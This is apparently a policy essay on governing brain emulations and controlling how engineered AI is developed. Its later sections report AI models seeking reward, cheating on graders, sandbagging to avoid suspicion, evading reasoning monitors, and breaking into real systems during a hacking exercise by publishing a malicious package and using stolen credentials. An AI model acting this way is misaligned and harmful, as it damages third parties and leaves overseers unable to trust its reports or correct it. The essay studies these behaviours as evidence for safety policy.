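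When most emulations live near subsistence, a modest advantage determines which ones can afford to run. Suppose, continuing the illustration, that lawyers who accept deletion do 50 percent more work on each machine, so that each machine brings in $30,000 a year instead of $20,000. If each emulation needs $10,000 a year for expenses other than hardware, the group can pay up to $20,000 a year to rent a machine, while an ordinary copy can pay only $10,000. As the group expands, it bids the rent above $10,000, and ordinary copies can no longer afford to run.

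A government could forbid this way of working, but its economy would then grow more slowly than a permissive neighbour's. If the neighbour's economy doubled every four weeks, it would be 64 times its original size after 24 weeks. Shulman expects other countries either to abandon their rules or to fall under the permissive country's influence, perhaps by force. Superorganisms would also have less to fear from war. An attack that destroyed the enemy but killed 90 percent of the attacker's own population would be a disaster for ordinary people. A superorganism could replace its dead from saved copies once it had new hardware, so the losses would be little different from the deletions of a normal working day.

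The strength of this step depends on how much emulations speed up growth. If Caplan is right that they would at most double the growth rate, from 3 to 6 percent, a permissive country would need about 24 years to double in size relative to a strict one. Governments could negotiate a treaty in that time. If growth is as fast as Hanson predicts, they would have to agree on one before the first emulation ran.

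Competition might force every group to accept risky alterations to its own minds, including some that raised productivity but caused more insanity or changed values. Shulman's solution is what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top, which would end that competition. The joint inspection teams that could police a treaty on dangerous AI could also police copying, and a larger version of this system could bind rival superorganisms into one world government. But equally loyal copies could staff a tyranny, so superorganisms would reduce the risk of endless competition while increasing the risk of a permanent government with bad values.

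The outcome would depend largely on what the first copies wanted, and competition might also change emulations' values before anyone stopped it. Shulman therefore suggests carefully selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations to make them more benevolent, so that any later world government would keep more of what humans care about.

Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, is mostly about scale. Teams share values more closely than nations do, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. A group that keeps returning to one saved copy also loses much of what its members learn in different jobs, because there may be no easy way to merge minds that have diverged. Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same gains more easily. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources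 and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

This is a good answer to the idea that superorganisms would grow until they ruled whole civilisations. The practical problem remains, because Hanson also expects most emulations to be temporary copies that end after a short task, and most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans. A clan is all the copies of one original person. *The Age of Em* warns that coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of firms and cities. Whether Shulman or Hanson is right, it would be worth drafting a rule to limit how many of a city's judges or police officers could come from one clan.

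### Who owns a copy and who may make one

Almost every other legal question about emulations depends on whether an emulation is legally a person. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) concludes that most legal systems could grant AI legal personality but none has to, and that all should refrain for now. An emulation has a stronger claim than a chatbot because it continues a particular human life, but courts might disagree. JURIST (2021) uses the television series *Upload* to examine how existing doctrine could deny personhood to uploaded minds even if they were as conscious and capable as living people. According to IEET's *The Right to be Uploaded*, lawyers today most commonly object that a person must have a body and human parents.

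Without new law, emulations would probably start with no rights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests beginning with rights against interference, such as the right to own property, to make contracts and to sue humans who cause harm. An emulation that could rent its own hardware, for example, would not have to obey whoever owned the machine it was running on. But the same property rights would let a large clan buy up hardware and influence, and the paper warns that some rights could make a takeover easier. What humans morally owe emulations is a separate question, but the answer would affect how generous the law should be.

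An emulation is also a file, and the company that paid for the scan may regard the file as its own. A statute could give the emulation control over the file and leave the company its machines. The law would also need a specific offence of stealing a mind. Hanson points out that a thief might turn a single stolen copy into millions and keep them hidden as tortured slaves. Computer security would have to prevent most such thefts, since the police might never find the copies.

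Consent is harder to define for copies than for ordinary workers. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, ask whether an emulation must honour a contract that the original person signed. The copy would remember signing it, so the case for holding the copy to it is stronger than the case for holding the signer's child to it. But a person who signs away the next fifty years of a copy's life may never have to live them. A legislature might reasonably limit the length of such contracts.

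Even copies that consent can be a problem in large enough numbers. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) compares copying with having children. In rich countries people may have as many children as they like, and the state supports those whose parents do not. That promise would bankrupt any state in which a parent could have a million children in an afternoon. Bostrom and colleagues argue that society can either set conditions on creating new minds or risk vast numbers of minds that receive only what they need to keep working, and that end when they no longer cover their costs. They prefer conditions, which could include requiring anyone who makes a new mind to first set aside enough money to give it an adequate life without further help.

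In the lawyer example, an endowment of $400,000 would provide $20,000 a year at a 5 percent return. Hanson's lender expected to be repaid the price of a machine. Few lenders would give away $400,000 instead, so there would be far fewer copies and wages would stay higher. But Bostrom and colleagues recognise that only global coordination could prevent the outcome Hanson describes, because otherwise copying would move to wherever it was cheapest. *The Age of Em* adds that enforcing worldwide limits would require strong surveillance, which would be hard to manage.

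### Liability, votes and shares of the wealth

If one copy commits fraud, a court has to decide which of the others should pay. Hanson suggested in 1994 that every copy be held responsible for what any of them did, and that punishment take the form of fines where possible, so that the group could buy insurance. A group with a dishonest member would face higher premiums and so have a reason to supervise its members. The rule is simple and would stop a criminal from hiding among identical copies. It is less fair to a copy that separated from the offender decades ago in subjective time, so a court might want to reduce the penalty as copies diverged. A copy saved just before the crime could also provide evidence of what the offender knew and intended, if the law allowed investigators to question or search it.

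Voting is harder because, if every emulation has a vote, a rich candidate can win an election by making enough copies of a loyal supporter. Bostrom and colleagues say that a democracy would have to choose between denying equal votes to some persons, restricting the creation of new voters, and letting people in effect buy votes by paying for copies. One way to deny equal votes would be to split a vote whenever a voter made a copy. If a voter made 999 copies, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote, so nobody would gain influence by copying.

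Vote-splitting would protect the human electorate, but the emulated workforce might object. In Horgan's interview for Scientific American, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson says that most emulations would descend from a few hundred people. If he is right, almost the entire workforce would share a few hundred votes, while biological humans kept several billion. Hanson's alternative is to weight each vote by the speed at which the voter runs. An emulation running at a hundred times human speed would have a hundred votes, and running many slow, cheap copies would bring no electoral advantage. But the authorities would have to monitor everybody's speed, and those who could afford fast hardware would have more votes. Any scheme also requires officials to count the voters, and *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a study of expert forecasts, notes that it may be unclear what counts as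 a distinct digital mind when several instances of one program run in parallel.

Bostrom and colleagues argue that everyone should receive part of the benefit of advanced machine intelligence because everyone alive would be exposed to its dangers, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of it. They calculate that 5 percent of world output would give every person $40,000 a year if the world economy were 50 to 75 times larger than it was in 2017. That growth would require about six doublings, which would take about two centuries at the past century's rate of one doubling of output per person every 35 years. At Hanson's rate of one doubling a month, it would take half a year.

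Bostrom and colleagues think that with so much wealth available, the exact size of the share would matter less than making sure it was not zero. They also see an advantage in agreeing early, while nobody knows who will own the most valuable machines. Most people would then gain from a bargain that insured them against being left with nothing. Once the winners know who they are, they will have much less reason to sign. The chapter sets out aims for policy and leaves the design of concrete measures to later work.

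### Whom to upload first

Feygin and colleagues give the most detailed answer to this question. They want volunteers aged 21 to 65, recruited worldwide, who are compassionate, satisfied with life and not much interested in power. They would exclude people with significant brain damage, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violent crime. They would also exclude researchers on the project and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer.

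Selection would have three stages. The project would advertise as widely as possible and collect basic information and a short essay from each applicant. It would then give the remaining applicants a long and deliberately slightly tedious series of personality tests, to discourage those who were not serious. Finally, a small group would live with one another and the research team for as long as the budget allowed, so that the team could see how they behaved outside the tests. The applicants would also have time to change their minds, which they would need because an upload would expose their private memories and, to some extent, those of their family and friends.

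Feygin and colleagues would prefer the first uploads to be a team of AI safety researchers, uploaded together so that no single emulation could go wrong unobserved. They reason that, without other controls, the first emulations' most important task would be to develop safeguards for humanity. The plan is sensible in outline, but some of its selection criteria are crude. A diagnosis of bipolar disorder, for example, is a poor predictor of whether someone would abuse power. The tests would also show only how a person behaves with one body and one lifetime, and the same person might behave differently with power over a million copies of themselves.

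A market would choose different people. Hanson expects firms to scan the smartest, most conscientious and most adaptable workers, and Caplan expects them to choose the most obedient. A careful public project would therefore have a lasting effect only if its volunteers kept an early lead. They might keep it, according to Hanson, if scanning a new brain cost far more than copying an existing emulation, because copies of the first few dozen people could then fill almost every job before latecomers had a chance. If scanning were cheap, firms would soon scan whomever they liked, and the selection committee's choices would matter much less. Shulman's plan for benevolent first emulations has the same weakness, unless those emulations act quickly to limit the competition.

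### Work already begun

Preparation has not gone far. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that almost nobody has tried to work out what legal protections for digital people might look like, and recommends research into which rights would be desirable and under what conditions. One private effort, *Legal Personhood for Digital Minds*, a series of posts on LessWrong, examines how existing United States law on personhood might apply to digital minds of all kinds. Hanson calls job insurance the most obviously helpful policy response to advanced AI, but has not persuaded anyone he knows who worries about AI to set it up.

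Medical research is better prepared because the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki already sets ethical principles for research on human subjects, including identifiable human data. Feygin and colleagues argue that the Declaration clearly covers uploading experiments and arguably covers later research on the emulation. An ethics committee could therefore require informed consent from the first volunteer under existing principles, even though no one has settled whether the resulting emulation could vote, own property or refuse to be copied.

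## Managing the order of research, computer security and openness

Property law and endowments would govern emulations once they existed, but governments and funders can also act earlier, through the research they pay for, the computers they protect and the results they publish. How much early action matters depends on how suddenly emulations would arrive, which Hanson and Shulman debated in 2008 in an online exchange later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a machine intelligence improving itself so fast that nobody can catch up with it.

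Hanson's post, "Emulations Go Foom", describes a fairly orderly race. No investors would put a trillion dollars into a project with a 1 percent chance of success, but once an attempt cost less than a billion, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade. Eventually one would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative, but probably very expensive to run. That project would then look for ways to cut costs, and would start selling emulations once they were substantially cheaper than the workers in some profession. Customers and regulators would need months or years to adjust. Hanson could not imagine many ways of emulating a brain, so he expected rivals to copy whatever worked and doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead. He thought the leader might make trillions of dollars but would not take over the world.

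This scenario depends on the first emulation being expensive. If the last missing piece arrived after decades of improvement in computers, the first emulation might cost less than a human worker from the start. There would then be almost no gradual stage in which everyone else catches up and adjusts.

### Which input comes last

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) simulates when emulation might arrive. In one case, scanning and neuron models are ready and only computing power is missing. Researchers would by then have emulated smaller animals, so anyone paying attention would know that a human emulation was coming. It would use about as much computing power as its makers could afford, leaving little for copies. Energy may be a further limit, because in some of Sandberg's scenarios an early emulation needs more electricity than the whole world now produces.

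If neuron models are the last technology that emulation needs, the breakthrough could be sudden. It might even follow a long period without visible progress, after most people had stopped watching the field. Computers would have kept improving in the meantime, creating a hardware overhang, in which there is already enough computing power to copy emulations or speed them up as soon as the first one works.

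Developing scanning last would also create an overhang, with the added problem that a few brains might serve as templates for a great many emulations.

Sandberg measures the overhang by how many emulations $1 million would pay for when the technology arrives, since emulations begin to compete with human workers at about $1 million each. When computing power comes last, the number is between 0.001 and 1, because running a single emulation costs the project between $1 million and $1 billion. When another input comes last, the number is often below 1,000, but it reaches several billion in the top quarter of scenarios. The most extreme results require the brain to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough to be late, and Sandberg is unsure how plausible they are. The inputs to the simulation are mostly Sandberg's own guesses, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The direction of the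 effect is much more certain, because the overhang grows every year that computers improve while another input is missing.

Emulation is especially prone to sudden jumps in usefulness because a nearly finished emulation may be almost useless. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes an exchange in which Hanson agrees with Yudkowsky that there is a "very sharp threshold" in how well an emulation runs as the technology improves. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compares emulation to stealing a technology rather than designing it. If an advanced civilisation kept its machines in a locked building nearby, people could get better at picking locks for years and gain nothing until the door opened. Another commenter answers that brains are not quite like this, because researchers can learn useful principles from them before emulation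 works. That is true, but those principles would go into brain-like AI. Society would get some warning that neuroscience was becoming powerful, but might not learn when the first emulated person would arrive.

Computing power no longer looks like the last input to arrive, since scanning and neuron models are both unfinished. Based on the figures in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 human emulations at once, if the emulations existed. That overhang is small and would be very expensive to use, so success now would still lead to something like Hanson's gradual scenario. If the world's computing power grew a thousandfold before the neuron models were ready, the same calculation would give about two million emulations.

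### Funding neuron models early

The obvious policy is to speed up neuron models and, if possible, slow down computers. Hanson reached roughly this view in a later blog post, and a 2014 LessWrong discussion, *OpenWorm and differential technological development*, applied it to a fundraising campaign for OpenWorm, an open project to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans*. The person who started it had pledged $250 and wondered whether Hanson's argument justified giving more. One participant thought the fear of a sudden leap was misplaced, because the faster cell simulation advances, the weaker the computers it will first run on. Another replied that if cell simulation became a big business, chipmakers might design chips for it. That could produce a second jump in computing power after the first emulations were running, although the chips and their software would take time to develop.

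Slowing progress in computer hardware is much less realistic. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about a joint talk with Shulman, Sandberg (2010) mentions slowing Moore's law as one possible precaution but asks who would want to do it. That question is harder to answer now that the companies building engineered AI buy most of their chips for reasons unrelated to brains. A funder of emulation research has no influence over that spending.

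The same post gives a reason to start on neuron models soon rather than plan a crash programme later. Shulman and Sandberg argued that some research is limited by rare insights and by experiments that must be done in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten. If neuron models are like this, more funding in the 2040s could not make up for the lost time. Sandberg also recognises that an attempt to bring emulation forward could get stuck on the neuroscience. Funders would then have paid for excellent scanners and would still face a late breakthrough with a large overhang.

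### Could the leader pull away?

Shulman's reply to Hanson, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", argues that even if emulation gets cheaper gradually, the project reaches a tipping point when running a copy of one of its own engineers costs less than hiring another person. From then on, it needs only more computing power to expand its research staff. It can run a copy at high speed while the copy studies a new subject, then duplicate the trained copy.

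Let s be the project's stock of knowledge, in researcher-years, h the amount of hardware it has, and e the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then accumulates at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s).

The feedback comes from e, which rises as the project learns to make emulations more efficient. Suppose that each doubling of knowledge doubles e, and that with one unit of hardware knowledge doubles every ten months. With ten units, the project would have ten times as many researchers and knowledge would double every month, growing 1,024-fold in ten months rather than twofold. If improvements become harder to find, so that e rises more slowly than s, the growth rate falls over time however much hardware the project has. Shulman argues that steady, moderate growth requires a rather special match between e and h, and that a large increase in h can turn slow progress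 into an explosion.

Shulman expected the project to get the hardware quite easily. A government that learned what the project had done would probably take it over and give it a large share of the country's server farms. A private firm that escaped notice could have fast emulations write books, music and games, sell these online without revealing who made them, and spend the proceeds on more computers.

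Hanson called the argument a "basic economic confusion", because using an emulated engineer in-house costs the project whatever a customer would have paid for that engineer's time. Being first to make emulations would therefore give the project wealth, but other people also have wealth they can invest in research. Shulman answered that nobody else could invest as effectively, because only the project would know how to make affordable emulated researchers, and selling them would risk giving away the design. Yudkowsky added that many software companies keep their source code private and sell only the service.

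Hanson's reasoning holds once rivals can rent emulated engineers on the market. Until then, the leader's advantage lasts as long as its secret does. Hanson expected leaks, but Shulman pointed out that companies and armed forces often keep technical secrets for months and sometimes much longer. Ten months of secrecy would be more than enough in the illustration above.

Shulman probably overestimated the size of the workforce when he spoke of many millions of copies running at once. The present cost of an emulation would have to fall about a hundredfold to approach a professional wage, which means using about 200 chips instead of 20,000. With today's computing power, a project with a tenth of the world's AI chips could then run 20,000 emulated researchers. That is still several times the staff of a billion-dollar project, and every one of them could be a copy of the project's best engineer.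 With a large overhang, many millions of copies would be realistic.

The two also disagreed about what to do. Shulman wanted development to be transparent and coordinated, preferably under treaties backed by inspection, because a government able to disarm its rivals safely would tend to do so. Hanson thought that treating emulation as a winner-take-all weapon might bring about the war Shulman feared. *Superintelligence 27*, from the same study guide to Bostrom's book, notes that a slower transition may be easier to control but is also more likely to leave power divided among several competing groups, which Shulman's singleton was meant to prevent.

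### Scanning brains before understanding them

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) give the most systematic treatment of these measures. They conclude that the danger probably depends on the order of the research, and that emulation is broadly safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They add, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start.

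Starting with more emulations has a benefit even if the fear is of too sudden a change, and it is clearest when the emulations are of different people. Suppose that an archive holds scans of 10,000 people when the neuron models are ready. The first emulations could then represent many professions, countries and political opinions. If the archive held only three scans, copies of those three people would have the early jobs and influence, and the clans described by Hanson would begin with an enormous lead. A larger archive would also make it harder for one project to choose a workforce entirely for its loyalty.

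However, scanning brains before understanding them also means that understanding comes late, which is Sandberg's case of a sudden breakthrough with little warning. The advice to scan early therefore conflicts with the advice to finish the neuron models early. The best order would be scans, then neuron models, then computing power. Since computing power is already well advanced, a funder can at most try to fill the archive while keeping the wait for neuron models short. Eckersley and Sandberg are right that this prediction depends more on the scenario, because if computers were still slow, most of the 10,000 would have to wait, and whoever decided the order would have much of the power that the archive was supposed to spread.

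An archive of scans also creates a security risk, because once the models exist, anyone who has copied a scan can run the person in it. Volunteers would have to trust the archive's security for as long as their scans remained readable, perhaps including decades before anyone could run them.

### When computing power is easy to steal

Eckersley and Sandberg also connect the danger to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Emulation appears comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in "CPU cycles", the basic steps of a computer's processor, but its arrival is more likely to destabilise relations between states if those cycles are easy to steal.

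An emulation needs computing time roughly as a person needs food and housing. In the 2008 debate, Hanson expected that free emulations might rent their hardware and face "eviction" if they did not pay. Yudkowsky doubted that a population much faster and more numerous than biological humans would tolerate this for more than a week. Shulman observed that most genocides of the previous hundred years involved robbing and killing a relatively prosperous minority. Eviction works only while the landlord controls the machine. If an emulation can break into a data centre, it can stay without paying and copy itself there, and the limits on copying discussed earlier become mostly ineffective.

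Insecure computers would reward the state that attacked first. A government that seized a rival's data centres would both gain a workforce and deprive the rival of one. Because each side would know this, each would have a reason to attack before the other did.

Security matters more as the overhang grows. A gang that stole 1 percent of today's AI chips could run about 20 emulations if each needed 20,000 chips, or about 2,000 if each needed only 200.

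Security that stops nearly every theft may be good enough for ordinary business, but it is a poor standard for minds. A bank can cancel a stolen card and refund the customer. Nobody can recall a copied person. Suppose that 1,000 organisations each hold emulations, and that each has a 0.1 percent chance a year of losing a file to thieves. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is

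1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 percent.

Encryption would help protect a stored scan, but a thief could keep an encrypted copy until somebody found a weakness in the encryption, which could happen long after the theft. Moving the original to a stronger standard would not protect the stolen copy. Encryption protects a running emulation less, because a computer ordinarily has to decrypt a program to run it. A running emulation therefore depends more on the security of the machine and the honesty of its operators than on the strength of the encryption.

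Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage by the time anyone can emulate a human brain. AI can find a system's weaknesses for its owner or for an attacker. But capable engineered AI will probably exist before emulations do, and *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a forum thread at the science-fiction project Orion's Arm, suggests that such an AI might be able to hack or enslave an uploaded person fairly easily. Eckersley and Sandberg's condition is therefore harder to meet if engineered AI comes first and attackers have better access to it than defenders.

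### Publishing the research

Eckersley and Sandberg think open emulation technology would be safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, but might be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They point to some arguments that security is achievable, so they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

When computers are secure, published emulation software is of limited use to criminals, who would still need a mind to emulate and computers to run it on. Publication would also weaken the monopoly that drives Shulman's explosion, because rivals could build affordable emulated researchers too. Outsiders could check the code for errors or for hidden changes that made emulations more obedient. If computers are insecure, however, criminals can steal a mind, take over the computers they need, and run the emulation with the published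 software.

In the discussion *OpenWorm and differential technological development*, OpenWorm's coordinator made a political case for openness. The coordinator argued that somebody will probably do this research eventually, and that if the public does not pay for it, private funders may do so and keep the results. The coordinator preferred to see power distributed "as a bulwark against tyranny". This argument is persuasive for basic research on a worm, but less so for the last few steps before a human emulation, when distributing the technology would also let more people run stolen emulations of people.

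A project could publish its neuron models, which describe how types of cell behave and contain nobody's memories, while keeping individual scans confidential. It could also hold back the finished emulation software until the organisations likely to use it had met a security standard. Security researchers already do something similar when they report a weakness privately to the software's maker and publish the details only after the maker has had time to fix it. The delay could not be very long if Hanson is right about leaks, but even a year would give operators time to prepare.

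The neuron models are also the part that some critics least want published. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the concern that others could take over partial brain emulations and use what they reveal to build dangerous AI. It also considers whether a closed-off project might be able to race to a full emulation instead. Better computer security would not address this concern, because AI developers can use a published neuron model without stealing it.

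## Controlling how engineered AI is developed

Publication rules and computer security keep a dangerous technology away from people who would misuse it. They protect much less against an intrinsically unsafe design, which would be dangerous even if only the company that built it had access to it. Supporters of design control fear that engineered AI will be intrinsically unsafe, so they want rules that apply during its development.

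Muehlhauser and Salamon made an early version of this argument in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). The chapter is now mainly of historical interest, because they had to reason about machines in general, without anything like today's language models to examine. They argued that a machine with almost any goal has reasons to keep itself running, to stop people from changing its goal and to acquire resources, and that if it were also far more capable than its makers, nobody could correct a badly chosen goal afterwards. They therefore wanted research on AI safety to outpace research on AI capability, so that the first superhuman AI would be safe.

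Supporters of design control can now point to actual events. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives two reasons for slowing down. First, he reports that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation. Second, in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the software that was grading them. The damage was small. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

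The strongest case for giving design control priority combines several points. Engineered AI already exists, and companies are now deciding how to train the next models. Training strongly influences how a model behaves, and only the developer controls training. Models that help to build their successors can also pass on their faults. Finally, researchers could make good use of more time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to show the behaviour that most needed study. Today's models do show it, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

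### What makes a design unsafe

Much of the worry about unsafe language model designs concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer chooses the tasks and the grader but does not directly specify the aims the model ends up with.

Traits can spread during this process even if the grader never rewards them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such traits with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

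change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is how strongly an answer shows the trait, w is the answer's reward, w̄ is the average reward and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose that half of a model's answers sound confident, and that the grader, which checks only whether answers are correct, passes 60 percent of the confident ones and 40 percent of the rest. If each round of training copies answers in proportion to their reward, the covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5. The share of confident answers therefore rises by 0.1, from 50 to 60 percent, and another round takes it to about 69 percent. Real training adjusts a model's internal numbers rather than copying answers, but a toy experiment in the paper gave the same kind of result. Reward depended only on an action's quality, yet a trait that went along with quality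 became more common, and a trait that went against it became rarer.

The trait developers worry about most is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and produces that instead of what its developers or users intended. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if training is varied enough. The toy model can't show developers how much variety is too much, but it suggests that more varied training, an ordinary way to make a model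 more capable, could also give it an aim that nobody chose.

It is hard to tell whether real models seek reward, because a reward-seeking model and an honest one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by changing what a model believes. The researchers train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then get a task that they can complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The copy whose leaders prefer honesty should break the promise less often than the other if the model is guided by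 its developers' preferences, and more often if it is guided by the grader's.

The researchers applied this test to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run with no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on. The average over 14 coding tests also moved towards the grader's preference, although there the disagreement was only about style, such as single or double quotation marks. An ordinary version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted 33 points towards the grader's supposed preference, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted 86 points.

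The method seems sound. The researchers first tried it on models they had trained to please a known party, and on short programming tasks it picked out the right party every time. But the o3 versions had no safety training, so the results show what capability training can instil and are weaker evidence about the models that companies release. They may not apply to every developer either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Perhaps Olmo's training was too short or too uniform for reward-seeking to be an advantage, or perhaps something in OpenAI's methods is unusual. Either explanation would mean that a developer's choices affect whether a model learns to seek reward, and design control depends on developers having that influence.

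If developers could read a model's reasoning, they might catch an unwanted aim before it did any harm. Many models write out a chain of thought before they act, but this record is incomplete. In the transcripts that Højmark and colleagues tested, the o3 versions wrote about their graders 30 to 32 percent of the time but took actions aimed at the grader 39 to 42 percent of the time. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned one. A Claude Mythos model once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". People know its reason only because the model wrote it down, and they would lose even this check if a model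 reasoned entirely in internal numbers.

Unchecked self-improvement would make both problems worse. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies. In full recursive self-improvement, an AI would repeatedly improve its own code, design and training without human involvement. If a reward-seeking model wrote the tasks and graders for its successor, the successor would learn whatever those tasks rewarded. The people nominally supervising it might have only a few weeks to find a fault that would take them months to understand.

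### What Claude models did on the open internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Each happened during a hacking exercise in which a model had to find secret text on a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's set-up had given them access.

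Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It needed an email address, so it tried to pay for a phone number with other people's payment credentials, and when that failed it found a free disposable email service. It then registered an account with PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software, and uploaded three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real security company's database. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation throughout these steps.

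Anthropic at first mostly accepted such statements. Its researchers later edited the evidence the model saw and restarted it from various points in the transcript. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Fresh copies that saw each piece of evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

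The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, but assumed that the attack was allowed because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the internet was real. This may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

These incidents do not clearly show that the models' design is intrinsically unsafe. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four, so more careful use would have been enough. The models were running without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. They acted alone, kept to the assigned task and concealed nothing. A search of about 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which needed a closer look for signs of internet access, found no other case as severe. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment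 and security efforts* (2026) also describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions there too, so the faulty set-up cannot fully explain the incidents.

Gaps in Anthropic's knowledge also strengthen the case for design control. Its tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and it could not find a single cause in the model's training. One of its newer types of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. If a more capable model had the same disposition, safety would depend entirely on the other safeguards working.

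Newer models do better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The security company Gray Swan measured a related fault, cheating on a task instead of doing it. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives a rate of 0.8 percent over 25 scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates of 50.9 percent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

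Such large differences between developers suggest that making models capable does not inevitably make them cheat, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to regulate training. But the low scores warrant some caution, because a reward-seeker that recognised the test would also avoid cheating on it. Højmark and colleagues show models recognising a test of this kind and choosing the answer they expected to look good. Even at a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent with 50 independent opportunities to cheat in a day would have a 33 percent chance of cheating at least once.

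### Safer designs and outside testing

Regulators could begin by favouring kinds of AI that are less likely to develop aims of their own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known proposal, called "Scientist AI". One part of the system would propose theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and estimate the uncertainty of each answer. The system would not pursue goals in the world, and its training would not reward it for pleasing people.

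Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system as a guardrail for more ordinary agents. If an agent proposed to upload a package to PyPI, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the upload if that probability exceeded a limit. It would not have been rewarded for finishing hacking exercises, so it should be less likely to convince itself that the internet was fake. But it would have to base its estimate on the agent's actions and surroundings, because the agent's own account can mislead a monitor that relies on it, as Anthropic found.

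This plan is commercially weak because customers pay for agents that finish jobs, and a developer could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be most likely to achieve some goal. A regulator could more easily rule out particular features, such as reasoning that people cannot read or training tasks known to reward cheating. Anthropic reduced biased reasoning by adding more exercises in good behaviour to its training, which is some evidence that such choices help.

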